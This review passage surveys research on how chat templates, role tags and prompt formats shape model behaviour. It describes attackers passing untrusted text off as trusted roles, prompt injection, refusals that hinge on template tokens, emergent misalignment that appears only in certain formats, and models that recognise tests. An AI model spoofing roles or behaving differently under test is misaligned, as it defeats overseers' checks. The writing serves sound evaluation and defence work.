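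The researchers discarded the hidden states of the tags themselves and trained a separate probe for each layer on the hidden states of the text. For a hidden state $h$, the probe gives each role $r$ the probability

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_{s} \exp(w_s \cdot h + b_s)}$$

where $w_r$ and $b_r$ are a vector and a number that the probe learns for that role. Answers often come after reasoning in the same template block, which might let the probe recognise them by position. The researchers prevented this by adding random filler text of varying length.

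They then applied the probes to three versions of the gardening conversation: one with the correct tags, one without tags, and one with the entire conversation inside a single user message. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that the middle-layer probe assigned to the original role of each kind of text.

| Kind of text | Correct tags | No tags | All tagged as user |
|---|---|---|---|
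| User's questions | 74 | 75 | 82 |
| Model's reasoning | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| Model's answers | 96 | 92 | 92 |

The tags made almost no difference. The reasoning and answers in the last column were tagged as the user's words, but the probe gave the user role a probability of only 2 per cent for the reasoning and 1 per cent for the answers.

Ye and colleagues ran a larger test on 200 real conversations, using four open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they put users' messages inside tool tags, the probability of the user role fell only from 84–100 per cent to 76–88 per cent, depending on the model. The probability of the tool role never exceeded 20 per cent. The style of the assistant's text outweighed tool tags even more.

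Even a leading space can count as style. Reasoning in gpt-oss begins directly after a special token, so an opening "The" is encoded as the token without a leading space. That token strongly raised the probability of the reasoning role, while the version with a space did not. In long system prompts, the probability of the system role declined with distance from the start, and inserting more system tags along the way did not restore it.

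### What the role probes leave open

Ye and colleagues conclude that the models represent "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as the same thing, and that style outweighs the tag when the two conflict. The evidence for the overlap is convincing, because probes trained only on the effect of tags also respond to style. But it does not show that the models lose the information from the tag.

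Suppose a simpler probe chooses only between reasoning and user, using a single score, positive for reasoning. On neutral text, a reasoning tag gives a score of 2 and a user tag gives −2, which correspond to probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent for reasoning. If reasoning style adds 5 to both scores, they become 7 and 3, and the probabilities become 99.9 and 95 per cent. The probe now classifies both texts as reasoning, but changing the tag still shifts the score by 4, as it did on neutral text. A later layer could use that difference.

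In the four-model test, moving users' messages into tool tags raised the probability of the tool role by 6 to 15 points. A probe trained on conversational text under different tags might identify the tag much better than one trained on web pages.

Probe scores are also hard to interpret when a user legitimately pastes a transcript into a message. A model that understands the transcript should represent some lines as the assistant's words, even though the user sent all of them. The probes have no category for "the assistant's words, quoted by the user", so a high assistant score need not mean that the model has mistaken the quotation for its own message. However, Ye and colleagues found that the scores predict how often attackers succeed in passing off untrusted text as trusted. This is evidence that the scores measure something relevant to the model's behaviour.

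### The same error under different tags

Chen and colleagues tested behaviour directly by inserting a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning. They kept only the tasks in which the model carried on without correcting the claim, then asked it to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result. In some versions, a copy of the claim appeared just before this instruction, as a user's message, as a calculator's output, or in a block labelled "memory" in a system message. A checksum confirmed that the claim was byte-for-byte identical in every version.

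A second language model judged whether each reply explicitly rejected the claim. The table shows the percentage of replies judged to do so for six of the 12 combinations of model and task type. Each figure comes from 30 tasks.

| Model and task | No copy | User's message | Calculator | "Memory" block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
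| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0.0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, maths | 53.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 76.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of the external versions made the model flag the error significantly more often, and nine of these results remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The size of the effect depended on the model and the task. For Llama on maths problems, the memory block was the most effective and the calculator version had almost no effect, while on ordering puzzles the user's message worked best.

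To test whether repeating the claim is enough to make the error easier to notice, Chen and colleagues put the second copy in Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning instead of the memory block. The model flagged the error in 16.7 per cent of cases without a second copy, 23.3 per cent with the copy in its reasoning, and 70.0 per cent with the copy in the memory block, so repetition accounts for little of the increase.

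It is less clear how much of the effect is due to the role tag and how much to the word "memory". When the claim was marked with brackets, the prefix "NOTE:" or a meaningless label, but given no new role, Qwen flagged the error in 33 to 40 per cent of cases. Chen and colleagues initially attribute the remaining 30 points to the role tag, but later acknowledge that the label's wording accounts for the larger share. In another test, they kept the system role and replaced "memory" with a nonsense word, and the rate fell to 30.0 per cent, no better than with brackets alone. The rate was 50.0 per cent with "note" as the label and 63.3 per cent with "retrieved".

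The plain user message is a cleaner test of role because it adds no descriptive label. It raised Qwen's rate to 43.3 per cent. That was 20 points higher than with a second copy in the model's own reasoning, but only slightly higher than with brackets and other neutral marks. The change was much larger for Llama, but the researchers did not run the full set of controls on that model.

### Flagging an error and getting the answer right

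The role had a much larger effect on whether models mentioned the error than on whether they solved the problem. Without a copy, Qwen flagged the error in only 17 per cent of cases but reached the right final answer in 77 per cent, compared with 80 per cent with the memory block. Llama's accuracy fell from 70 to 57 per cent with the memory block, but a difference of that size could be chance with 30 tasks. The models therefore often recalculated the result without commenting on the mistake.

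Chen and colleagues argue that models have learned to respond to other people's claims but not to treat a line of their own reasoning as something to reject. The results of general warnings support this account. When the researchers told Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors, or gave it similar instructions, it flagged the claim in at most 23.3 per cent of cases.

The difference between internal and external claims also appeared in the opposite test, on problems the models had originally solved correctly. When the researchers put a wrong claim in Qwen's own reasoning, its final answer to the maths problems adopted the claim about 83 per cent of the time, compared with at most 3.3 per cent when the same claim came from an external role. Instructing the model to treat the memory block as true and not to verify it raised adoption of claims from that block to 70 per cent. The tag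 affects how likely a model is to adopt a claim, but ordinary wording elsewhere in the prompt can counteract this effect.

### How tags can lose to style and still change behaviour

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions seem to, partly because their texts differ in style. Ye and colleagues used whole messages in which almost every sentence is a clue to the speaker. The other study used claims such as 5 × 16 = 96, which could come from anyone, so the tag is one of the few clues available. The role probes identified tags accurately on neutral web text, so the models do register tags when style gives no competing information.

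The tags were also in different places. In the gardening test, a single pair of tags enclosed a long conversation, so most of the text was far from either tag. Chen and colleagues put one short claim in its own message, immediately before the instruction to look for errors. A model is likely to comment on a user message that contains only a claim. That is a real effect of the role, but it doesn't require the model to track who wrote every sentence in a long prompt.

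Chen and colleagues' memory block also included the word "memory", which describes where the text came from. Ye and colleagues found that plain statements about a passage's source also shift the role probes' output. The strong effect of "memory" is therefore compatible with their view that models infer roles from ordinary words as well as tags.

The choice of models also matters. The study of errors found its largest effects in models that Ye and colleagues did not probe. Both studies tested gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B. In gpt-oss-20B, none of the role changes had a significant effect, although its high starting rate left little room for improvement. Qwen3-30B had more room, since it flagged only about half of the errors at the start, but it improved only with the memory block, not with the user's message or the calculator version.

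Ye and colleagues measured internal representations, while Chen and colleagues measured replies. Chen and colleagues also trained a probe to predict which errors Qwen would flag, but it was right only 57.3 per cent of the time, the same as always guessing the more common outcome. The probe used the final layer's activations, averaged over the added message and the audit instruction, so it could easily have missed a signal at a few tokens or in an earlier layer. A better comparison would write the same claim in several styles, put each version under every tag, and record both the role probabilities and the model's reply.

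### Refusals and the opening of the reply

The template also affects how the assistant behaves, including when it refuses a request. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the template tokens between the user's request and the reply. They found that various safety-trained models rely heavily on information gathered at these tokens when deciding whether to refuse. They consider this a weakness and report that reducing the safety mechanism's dependence on these tokens is a promising way to make refusals more robust.

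These tokens come directly before the reply, so a strong safety signal there might reflect their position more than their being part of a role tag. The same concern applies to the question mark in Chauhan and colleagues' puzzles.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reinserts the tokens that open an assistant message partway through a reply. In Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models, the difference between harmful and harmless content was far easier to read from the inserted tokens than from the generated words, and it became clearer as the reply got longer. Late position alone doesn't explain this, because the generated words also come late in the text. One likely reason is that the opening of a message triggers a new choice of how to respond. This result shows only that the signal is readable. The evidence that models depend on it comes mainly from *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*.

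### Less varied replies

Chat templates can also make a model's replies more alike. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small chat models the same instructions with and without their templates. The nine tasks included finishing stories, answering questions and recommending books. For six of the tasks, they measured variety as one minus the cosine similarity between two replies to the same prompt, averaged over pairs of replies. A pair scores zero when both replies have the same meaning by this measure. For the other three tasks, they used the entropy of the topics or titles the model chose.

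Replies were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For one set of story endings, Llama-3-8B's variety score was 0.38 without the template and 0.19 with it. Requests for 1,024 random news items produced overwhelmingly science stories with the template, but a wide range of topics with the bare instruction. Sampling words more randomly increased variety in both conditions, but less with the template.

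When Yun and colleagues replaced the special tokens with meaningless strings but kept the layout and the word "user", variety improved only slightly, so the tokens were not the main cause. Writing "user" and "assistant" as plain text worked somewhat better, but variety was still well below its level with the bare instruction. So even ordinary words that suggest a conversation can bring back habits from chat training.

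Removing a chat model's template generally makes its answers more varied, but may also make them worse. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with a template, then tested it with and without the template. Removing it lowered accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems from 39 to 24 per cent, raised accuracy on HumanEval's programming problems from 16 to 30 per cent, and made no difference on MMLU. Contrary to the general pattern, it also made the model's travel and book recommendations less varied.

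A version trained and used without any template scored 44 per cent on GSM8K, higher than the template version, and gave more varied replies on eight of the nine tasks. It scored lower on the programming problems, at 13 per cent. A model therefore does not always need role tags to give good answers. Much of the benefit of a template seems to come from using the same format in training and in use.

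### When the same format makes a model less safe

Using the same format throughout can also have a drawback. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on GSM8K, whose problems are unrelated to harmful requests. They tested the models on 400 harmful requests and counted the replies that GPT-4 gave the highest score for harmfulness.

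When fine-tuning and testing used the same minimal chat template, maths accuracy rose from 20 to 33 per cent, and harmful replies rose from 2.8 to 11.0 per cent. With a template that had no chat tags, harmful replies rose from 11.8 to 40.1 per cent. Restoring the chat tags for testing cut that model's harmful replies to 7.8 per cent of requests, and it still solved 32 per cent of the maths problems. Fine-tuning had apparently weakened refusals mostly in the format used for training.

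The most effective strategy was to fine-tune without the safety prompt, a system message asking the model to be safe and respectful, and add it afterwards. With the minimal chat template in training, this reduced harmful replies to 1.1 per cent and kept most of the gain in maths. Using the safety prompt in both training and testing gave 18.1 per cent harmful replies, but removing it for testing lowered the figure to 6.8 per cent, so the mismatch itself seems to have helped.

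A mismatch does not always help. A model trained with the minimal chat template gave more harmful replies (20.5 per cent) when tested with a wordier template that had no safety prompt. These results come from older models and combine changes of tags with changes of wording, but they suggest that a model can learn a habit in one format without fully carrying it over to another.

### Adding the role to every token

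A role tag at the edge of a message has to influence hundreds of tokens after it. Ye and colleagues cite several proposals that would instead strengthen the role signal in the token vectors themselves, including work by Zverev and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, both from 2025. In its simplest form, the idea is to add a vector for the role to each token's starting vector:

$$x_i = e(t_i) + s(r_i)$$

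Here $e(t_i)$ is the usual vector for token $t_i$, and $s(r_i)$ is a learned vector for the role $r_i$ of the message that contains it. The word "delete" would then have a different starting vector in a user's message than in a tool's output. The software would choose the role vector based on where the text came from, so nobody could change it by typing something that looks like a tag.

In the single-score example, the tag contributed 2 or −2, and reasoning style contributed 5. If a stronger role signal contributed 6 or −6 instead, reasoning-style text in a user's message would score −1, and the probability of reasoning would fall from 95 to 27 per cent. But this depends on the signal persisting through the layers. In the four models that Ye and colleagues probed, style outweighed the tags from the early layers onward. A model with role vectors could learn to ignore them too if style predicts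 its training text just as well.

Training would therefore need to include many examples in which a text's style does not match its role. Developers would also have to train existing models to use the new vectors, and the software would have to reliably record the source of every token. It would also need a rule for quotations, such as a user's message that contains part of a web page. Ye and colleagues did not test these proposals, but they suggest using role probes to check whether such a change alters how a model represents the speaker or only teaches it to recognise familiar attacks.

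## What format dependence means for testing, and what reduces it

A benchmark score usually comes from one prompt format. If other separators or labels would have produced different scores, a reader can't tell whether the published one is typical or extreme. With 10,000 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is at most about half a percentage point. Adding more questions doesn't reduce the error from the choice of format, because they all use the same one.

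### When two models swap places

Suppose two models take the same test in five formats, with these invented scores in per cent:

| Format | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 69 |
| 2 | 72 | 68 |
| 3 | 61 | 67 |
| 4 | 75 | 70 |
| 5 | 73 | 66 |

Model A averages 71 and model B averages 68, but a tester who happened to pick format 3 would find B six points ahead. The better choice depends partly on who will write the prompts. A developer who controls the format should choose A and use format 4. If prompts will arrive in many layouts, B may be safer, because its score never falls below 66.

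Testing two models in a single format can easily rank them in the wrong order. Suppose model A's true average is 3 points higher than model B's, and each model's score varies between formats with a standard deviation of 4 points, independently of the other's. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, and B scores higher in about 30 per cent of formats. Averaging over ten formats reduces that standard deviation to 1.8 points and the chance of a wrong order to about 5 per cent. Real models may do badly in some of the same formats, which would make reversals rarer, but in Su and colleagues' test of 30 delimiters, the choice of delimiter changed which model led.

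Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, made an early case for testing with many prompts. They had GPT-3.5 write alternative instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty ones by hand. That left about 240 versions per task for ten simple word puzzles and 175 per task for 15 harder problems. To measure how well the instructions agreed on the ranking of models, they used Kendall's W:

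$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}$$

A model's rank sum is the total of its ranks across all the instructions, and $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between these rank sums and their average. $S_{\max}$ is the value $S$ would have if the models ranked in the same order under every instruction. With two instructions and three models, identical rankings give rank sums of 2, 4 and 6, so W is 1. Opposite rankings give 4, 4 and 4, so W is 0. If only the top two models swap places, W is 0.75.

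W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the word puzzles and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the harder problems. One model, T0pp, ranked first of 11 with one instruction and ninth with another. That pair is an extreme case. The 175 instructions form more than 15,000 pairs, and each score came from only 100 questions, so chance alone would produce some large reversals. W is better evidence because it uses all the instructions, although the small samples lower it too.

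These instructions differed in wording, not layout, so the figures don't measure format sensitivity. They do show how unpredictable the effect of a small edit can be. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28 per cent and raised that of a larger one by 46 per cent.

The full experiment took more than 6.5 million evaluations, about 200 times as many as a single instruction per task would have needed. Mizrahi and colleagues left closed models out of the main test partly because running it on GPT-4 would have cost thousands of dollars. Most testers need far fewer prompts, as the ten-format calculation suggests, and methods such as Sclar and colleagues' sampling scheme find the best and worst formats with fewer evaluations.

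They also argued that the right way to summarise results depends on what the summary is for, as with models A and B. On the word puzzles, LLaMA-based models did about as well as T5-based models when each had its best instruction, but worse on average across instructions.

At the time, large benchmarks such as BIG-bench and HELM used one instruction per task, and the developers of GPT-4, Gemini and LLaMA did not publish the instructions behind their scores. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) wrote that many large benchmarks still relied on a single format.

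### Safety tests in a single format

An unlucky prompt format usually lowers a model's score on a knowledge test by some points, but in a safety test it can almost completely hide a harmful behaviour that is common in another format.

The clearest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. They misbehaved more when the researchers asked questions in a coding context.

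Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether diluting insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations removes the misalignment it causes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the two, then asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a system prompt. The system prompt told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string, as if completing code. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

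| Model | No template, any mix up to 90% insecure code | Template, 20% insecure code | Template, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

A developer who asked only the plain questions would have concluded that the dilution worked. Further training on good behaviour left a similar but much smaller difference between the plain and templated questions. After 10,000 helpful examples, a GPT-4o model first trained entirely on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 0.41 per cent of its answers (about ten of 2,400) were misaligned when the template was used.

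The template contains the word "code" and changes what the model has to write as well as the layout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the word. A question's topic can also trigger misaligned answers. A GPT-4o model trained on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes, answered the quick-buck question harmlessly, but 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question was about the maritime industry.

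Another case in the same paper depends more directly on format. In an earlier experiment, Betley and colleagues had trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, among 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked the model to put its answer between a start tag and an end tag. The trained models normally identified themselves as ChatGPT, but when a question asked for the tags, they gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. The tags have nothing to do with Hitler, so the models can only have learned the connection from the training examples.

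### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer an explanation for this dependence on form. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded its hidden states for the training prompts and averaged them. They measured the distance of each of 822 test prompts from that average, as one minus the cosine similarity. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the prompts that had been closer to the average. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

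The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts any single answer. The researchers averaged answers in groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Distance also reflects a prompt's topic, not only its format.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data but kept its content, for example by turning a chat answer about a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos into a Python function that returns the same sentence. Across the models and datasets they tested, such changes reduced misalignment on the standard questions by an average of 52.5 per cent. If the training format affects where the misbehaviour appears, a test in only one format can miss it.

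Passing a test in one format is still useful evidence about that format. If a model gives no harmful answers in 800 independent attempts, solving (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰ = 0.05 shows with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate p is below about 0.4 per cent. But this limit applies only to prompts like those tested. The diluted GPT-4o models gave harmful answers at about that rate on plain questions, and more than 50 times as often with the template. A failure is easier to interpret, because harmful answers in any realistic format show that the model can produce them.

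### Whether models recognise a test by its format

A model might also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it does with real users. Researchers often look for this awareness by training a probe to separate test questions from ordinary requests. But test questions tend to have numbered options and rigid layouts that ordinary requests lack, so the probe may be detecting the layout rather than the model's awareness.

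Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by varying purpose and format independently. For the missing combination of real use and test-like layout, she used ordinary user requests rewritten as multiple-choice or structured problems. For test items in a conversational format, she used the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning dataset. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

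| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Ordinary requests | Ordinary requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third kinds only | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The usual probe, in the first row, tracks format almost perfectly. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe responds to layout rather than formal tone.

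Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned to recognise the purpose of a prompt is less certain. The probe correctly classified every opening line of a dialogue, though these lines give a reader little reason to suspect a test, so it may have learned to recognise the dataset. A language model wrote all the rewritten requests, so the probe could also have picked up that model's style. Testing the probe on examples from sources absent from its training data would help to settle this.

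The models' own judgments show a similar dependence on format. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues asked 37 open models to tell test conversations from real ones (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, 2026). They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test conversation as more likely to be a test than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model reached 0.714. On Devbunova's crossed prompts, the best result was 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

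But they also found evidence that something in the hidden states survives a change of surface form. Rewriting a set of questions about whether a model is under its developer's oversight lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, yet a probe trained on the original questions still separated the rewritten ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, the probe was trained and tested on versions of the same question set, so it may rely on subject matter that the rewriting preserved.

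Nayan and colleagues pushed the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B along a direction that separates tests from real use. Pushing towards "test" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, and pushing towards "real use" lowered it by the same amount. This effect is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

Format may matter less as models grow. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. Below 5 billion parameters, over 90 per cent of the stated reasons concerned the task's formatting or artificial-looking details such as made-up names. Near 12 billion, the share was about 60 per cent, and more of the reasons concerned known benchmarks or the purpose of the question. A model's stated reason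 may not be its real one, as the researchers acknowledge. Removing telltale features from the prompts changed the models' classification in 48 per cent of cases on average, which partly supports the stated reasons, but the edits changed wording as well as layout.

These studies give testers a reason to format some safety questions like ordinary prompts, though none of them establishes how the largest current models recognise tests. Nayan and colleagues recommend varying the templates and checking for effects of multiple-choice structure and option labels.

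### Comparing the remedies

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several methods for making models less sensitive to format. They tested them on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two solved examples, and the ten formats per task varied the separators, spacing, capitals and numbering, following Sclar and colleagues. For each model, they used a statistical test over the 52 tasks to determine whether a method gave a smaller spread across formats than ordinary prompting.

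### Calibration

One reason a format can lower accuracy is that it makes the model favour a particular label whatever the input. Batch calibration estimates this bias from a group of $B$ inputs and subtracts it. For input $x_i$, the chosen label is

$$\hat y_i = \arg\max_y \Big(\log p(y \mid x_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} \log p(y \mid x_k)\Big).$$

The method takes the logarithm of each label's probability, subtracts the average of that logarithm over the batch, and chooses the label with the highest result. With two labels, this amounts to comparing each input's log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two labels' probabilities) with the batch average.

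Suppose a format makes a model favour "negative" for film reviews, and the batch contains four reviews, of which the first two are positive:

| Review | Probability of "positive" | Log odds | Log odds minus the average of −1.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.76 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −2.94 | −1.51 |

Without calibration, the model labels all four reviews negative. After calibration, the first two have positive scores, and all the labels are right. If another format shifted every log odds by the same amount, the average would shift with them and the calibrated labels would stay the same. Calibration can't help if the format changes the reviews' ranking by log odds, for example because the model no longer finds the relevant example for one of them.

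In the experiment, calibration raised average accuracy on all eight models and reduced the spread on six. This suggests that much of the format sensitivity in such tasks comes from a general bias towards certain labels. The results also fit the idea that a format can disturb the last step, where the model turns its judgment into an answer word, without much affecting the judgment, although such a bias could also arise earlier in the model.

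The method fails when one label is in fact more common. Suppose all four reviews are positive, with log odds of 2.9, 2.2, 1.4 and 0.8. The average is about 1.8, so calibration wrongly relabels the last two as negative. Seleznyov and colleagues tested this by making the most common class 90 per cent of the examples in each task. They then ranked the methods by Matthews correlation, a score that does not reward a model for always guessing the common class. The table gives the average rank, where 1 is best.

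| Method | Original tasks | One class at 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary prompting | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Averaging over templates | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Calibration fell from second place to third, behind using no mitigation at all. It adds almost no computing time, but it needs the probability of every label and a batch with a roughly even mix of labels. It also works only for classification, so it can't help when the model is writing an essay or a program.

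### Averaging over templates

Another remedy is to ask the same question in $N$ formats and combine the answers. Template ensembling averages the probabilities:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, f_i)$$

where $f_i$ is the $i$-th format. If three formats give "positive" a probability of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.57, and the ensemble chooses "positive" although one format would not have. The cost is $N$ runs of the model for each question.

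One very bad format can make the average favour the wrong answer. If three formats give "positive" probabilities of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.05, two of them favour "positive", but the average is 0.4 and the ensemble chooses "negative". Seleznyov and colleagues saw this when they inspected the members of their ensembles. Averaging reduced the spread on four of the eight models, but it gave lower accuracy than ordinary prompting.

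A majority vote limits the damage, because a format that is confidently wrong still has only one vote. In the last example, "positive" would win by two to one. Voting also needs only the answers and no probabilities, so it works with closed models. The researchers tried it on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, using ten of the tasks:

| Model | Accuracy: one format, vote | Spread: one format, vote |
|---|---|---|
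| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1, 74.2 | 4.5, 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4, 62.5 | 3.2, 1.8 |

The vote reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The two large models had less to gain than the small ones, since Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had average spreads of 16.1 and 19.0 points on the same ten tasks. But the large models' spread could still reach 8 to 10 points on single tasks.

### Penalties for sensitivity and training on varied formats

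Sensitivity-aware decoding tries to avoid answers that depend on accidental features of the prompt. It runs the model on several altered versions of the input, measures how much the predictions vary, and chooses the answer with the highest value of

$$\alpha P(y \mid x) - (1-\alpha)s$$

where $s$ is the measured sensitivity and $\alpha$ sets the balance between probability and stability. It ranked last in both columns of the table. The implementation may be partly to blame, because it altered the input by replacing random tokens. An answer that survives a missing word will not necessarily survive a new separator.

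Fine-tuning on varied formats had the highest accuracy, which is unsurprising because it was the only method in the ranking that learned from correct answers. It did little for robustness, since the spread fell on only one of the eight models, rose on another and showed no significant change on the other six. When the training data came from a different collection, accuracy fell below that of ordinary prompting. The researchers also tried adding a penalty whenever the model gave different predictions for two formats of the same question, but this gave lower accuracy and a larger spread than fine-tuning without the penalty. Su and colleagues had no more success training on random delimiters, so showing a model many formats does not seem to be enough to make it robust.

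The standard deviation across formats also rose in every model when Seleznyov and colleagues had the model write its answer instead of comparing the probabilities of the valid labels. For Gemma 2 9B, it rose from 1.5 to 16 points. They required written answers to match exactly, so Hua and colleagues' objection applies, and some of the rise must come from correct answers marked wrong because of their form. Hua and colleagues, however, had found comparing probabilities unstable for the same Gemma model. The two solved examples in Seleznyov and colleagues' prompts may explain the difference, because they show the model that a bare label should come next.

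### Markup with reserved tokens

The remedies so far leave the prompt as plain text. *LLMON* (Hind, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a markup language with six reserved tokens that mark where a tag opens and closes. The tags can have any name, such as "instruction" or "data". The tokeniser never splits the reserved tokens or merges them with neighbouring text, so the boundaries are tokenised the same way whatever surrounds them. The tokens still mark only the edges of a passage, unlike role signals in the token vectors.

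A prompt in this language can contain several named instructions and a final section that selects one. For example, it might ask for five fruits, the sum of 12 and 8, and a haiku, and then select only the sum. The researchers wrote a test of 100 such prompts, and another language model judged the responses. They trained two small models on 2.9 billion tokens of examples, either in the new markup or with an ordinary chat template. The table gives the scores as percentages.

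| Training | Granite, selection test | Granite, MMLU | Qwen, selection test | Qwen, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 61.5 | 27.8 | 65.1 |
| Chat template | 0.0 | 40.0 | 0.4 | 48.5 |
| New markup | 84.0 | 43.4 | 83.4 | 47.3 |

The models evidently learned to use the tags, and they scored slightly higher on the selection test with a twelfth of the training data. But the comparison is biased towards the markup, because only the models trained on it had seen a section that selects an instruction. Both kinds of training lowered MMLU scores by 17 to 22 points, so the markup is unlikely to be the main cause of that loss.

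A second experiment, which needed no training, used software to read the boundaries from the tags and block attention from the response to the unselected instructions. Scores on the same test rose from 41–43 per cent to 69–72 per cent in three models already trained to follow instructions. This is more dependable than relying on attention heads to follow the boundaries, because the software enforces them. The method requires control over the model's attention, which customers of a closed model do not have.

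Hind and colleagues present the markup partly as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads. Their test contains competing instructions but no attacks. They also did not vary the layout inside or around the tags, so it is unknown whether reserved tokens reduce the spread between formats.

### Which formatting advice has measurements behind it

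The measurements support some rules that are narrower than the common advice to use tags, Markdown headings and clear delimiters. Ending a prompt on a complete token, with no trailing space, prevents a fault that can ruin the answer. Using the same labels in every solved example and in the question is also well supported, since all of Bai and colleagues' models did better when the marks repeated. Naming the delimiter in the prompt raised average accuracy in Su and colleagues' tests, although part of the gain probably came from describing the task.

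No published comparison in this area supports a general preference for Markdown, JSON, tables or plain text. The best format changed between models in He and colleagues' tests, and between text lengths for Claude Sonnet 5 in Eliav's. Advice to use a certain format may still be sound for one model, particularly if its developer trained it on that format, but a user has to test that model to know. The evidence for putting tags around instructions and data is similarly limited, because the gains from LLMON came with special training or enforced masking and do not show that typing tags into an ordinary prompt has the same effect.

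### Checking a prompt before relying on it

A user can test how much a prompt depends on its format without access to the model's internals. The steps below follow from the results above, but the numbers in them are rules of thumb.

1. Collect at least 200 typical inputs with known answers, and set some aside for a final check. Keep the wording, the solved examples and their order fixed.
2. Run the original prompt twice. Any difference between the two runs is random variation, and a change of format has to exceed it to mean much.
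3. Draw about ten formats at random from the layouts that could plausibly occur. Vary the mark after each label, the delimiter between examples, the capitals, the list numbering, and Markdown against plain text. For a safety check, add the forms in which the system will really receive requests, such as code templates, JSON and tool output.
4. For each format, record the exact prompt including the chat template, the model version, the accuracy, the share of readable outputs and every individual answer. The readable share helps to separate wrong answers from answers that the scoring program missed. The individual answers can reveal changes that cancel out in the average.
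5. Stop when more formats are unlikely to change the decision. For an average, divide the standard deviation between formats by the square root of their number. If the standard deviation is 4 points, 16 formats give an error of about 1 point.
6. If the worst case matters more, use the rule that the next random format has a chance of 1/(k + 1) of scoring below all k formats so far. After 19 formats, that chance is 5 per cent. For harmful behaviour, stop at the first confirmed failure and fix the system before testing again.
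7. If the differences are small enough for the purpose, keep one format and don't let software or colleagues alter it. If they are large, try a majority vote over several formats, or calibration when the answers are labels in roughly equal numbers. Test the chosen arrangement on the inputs set aside, because the best of ten formats has probably been lucky to some extent.

A new model version calls for a new check, because good formats transfer poorly even between closely related models.
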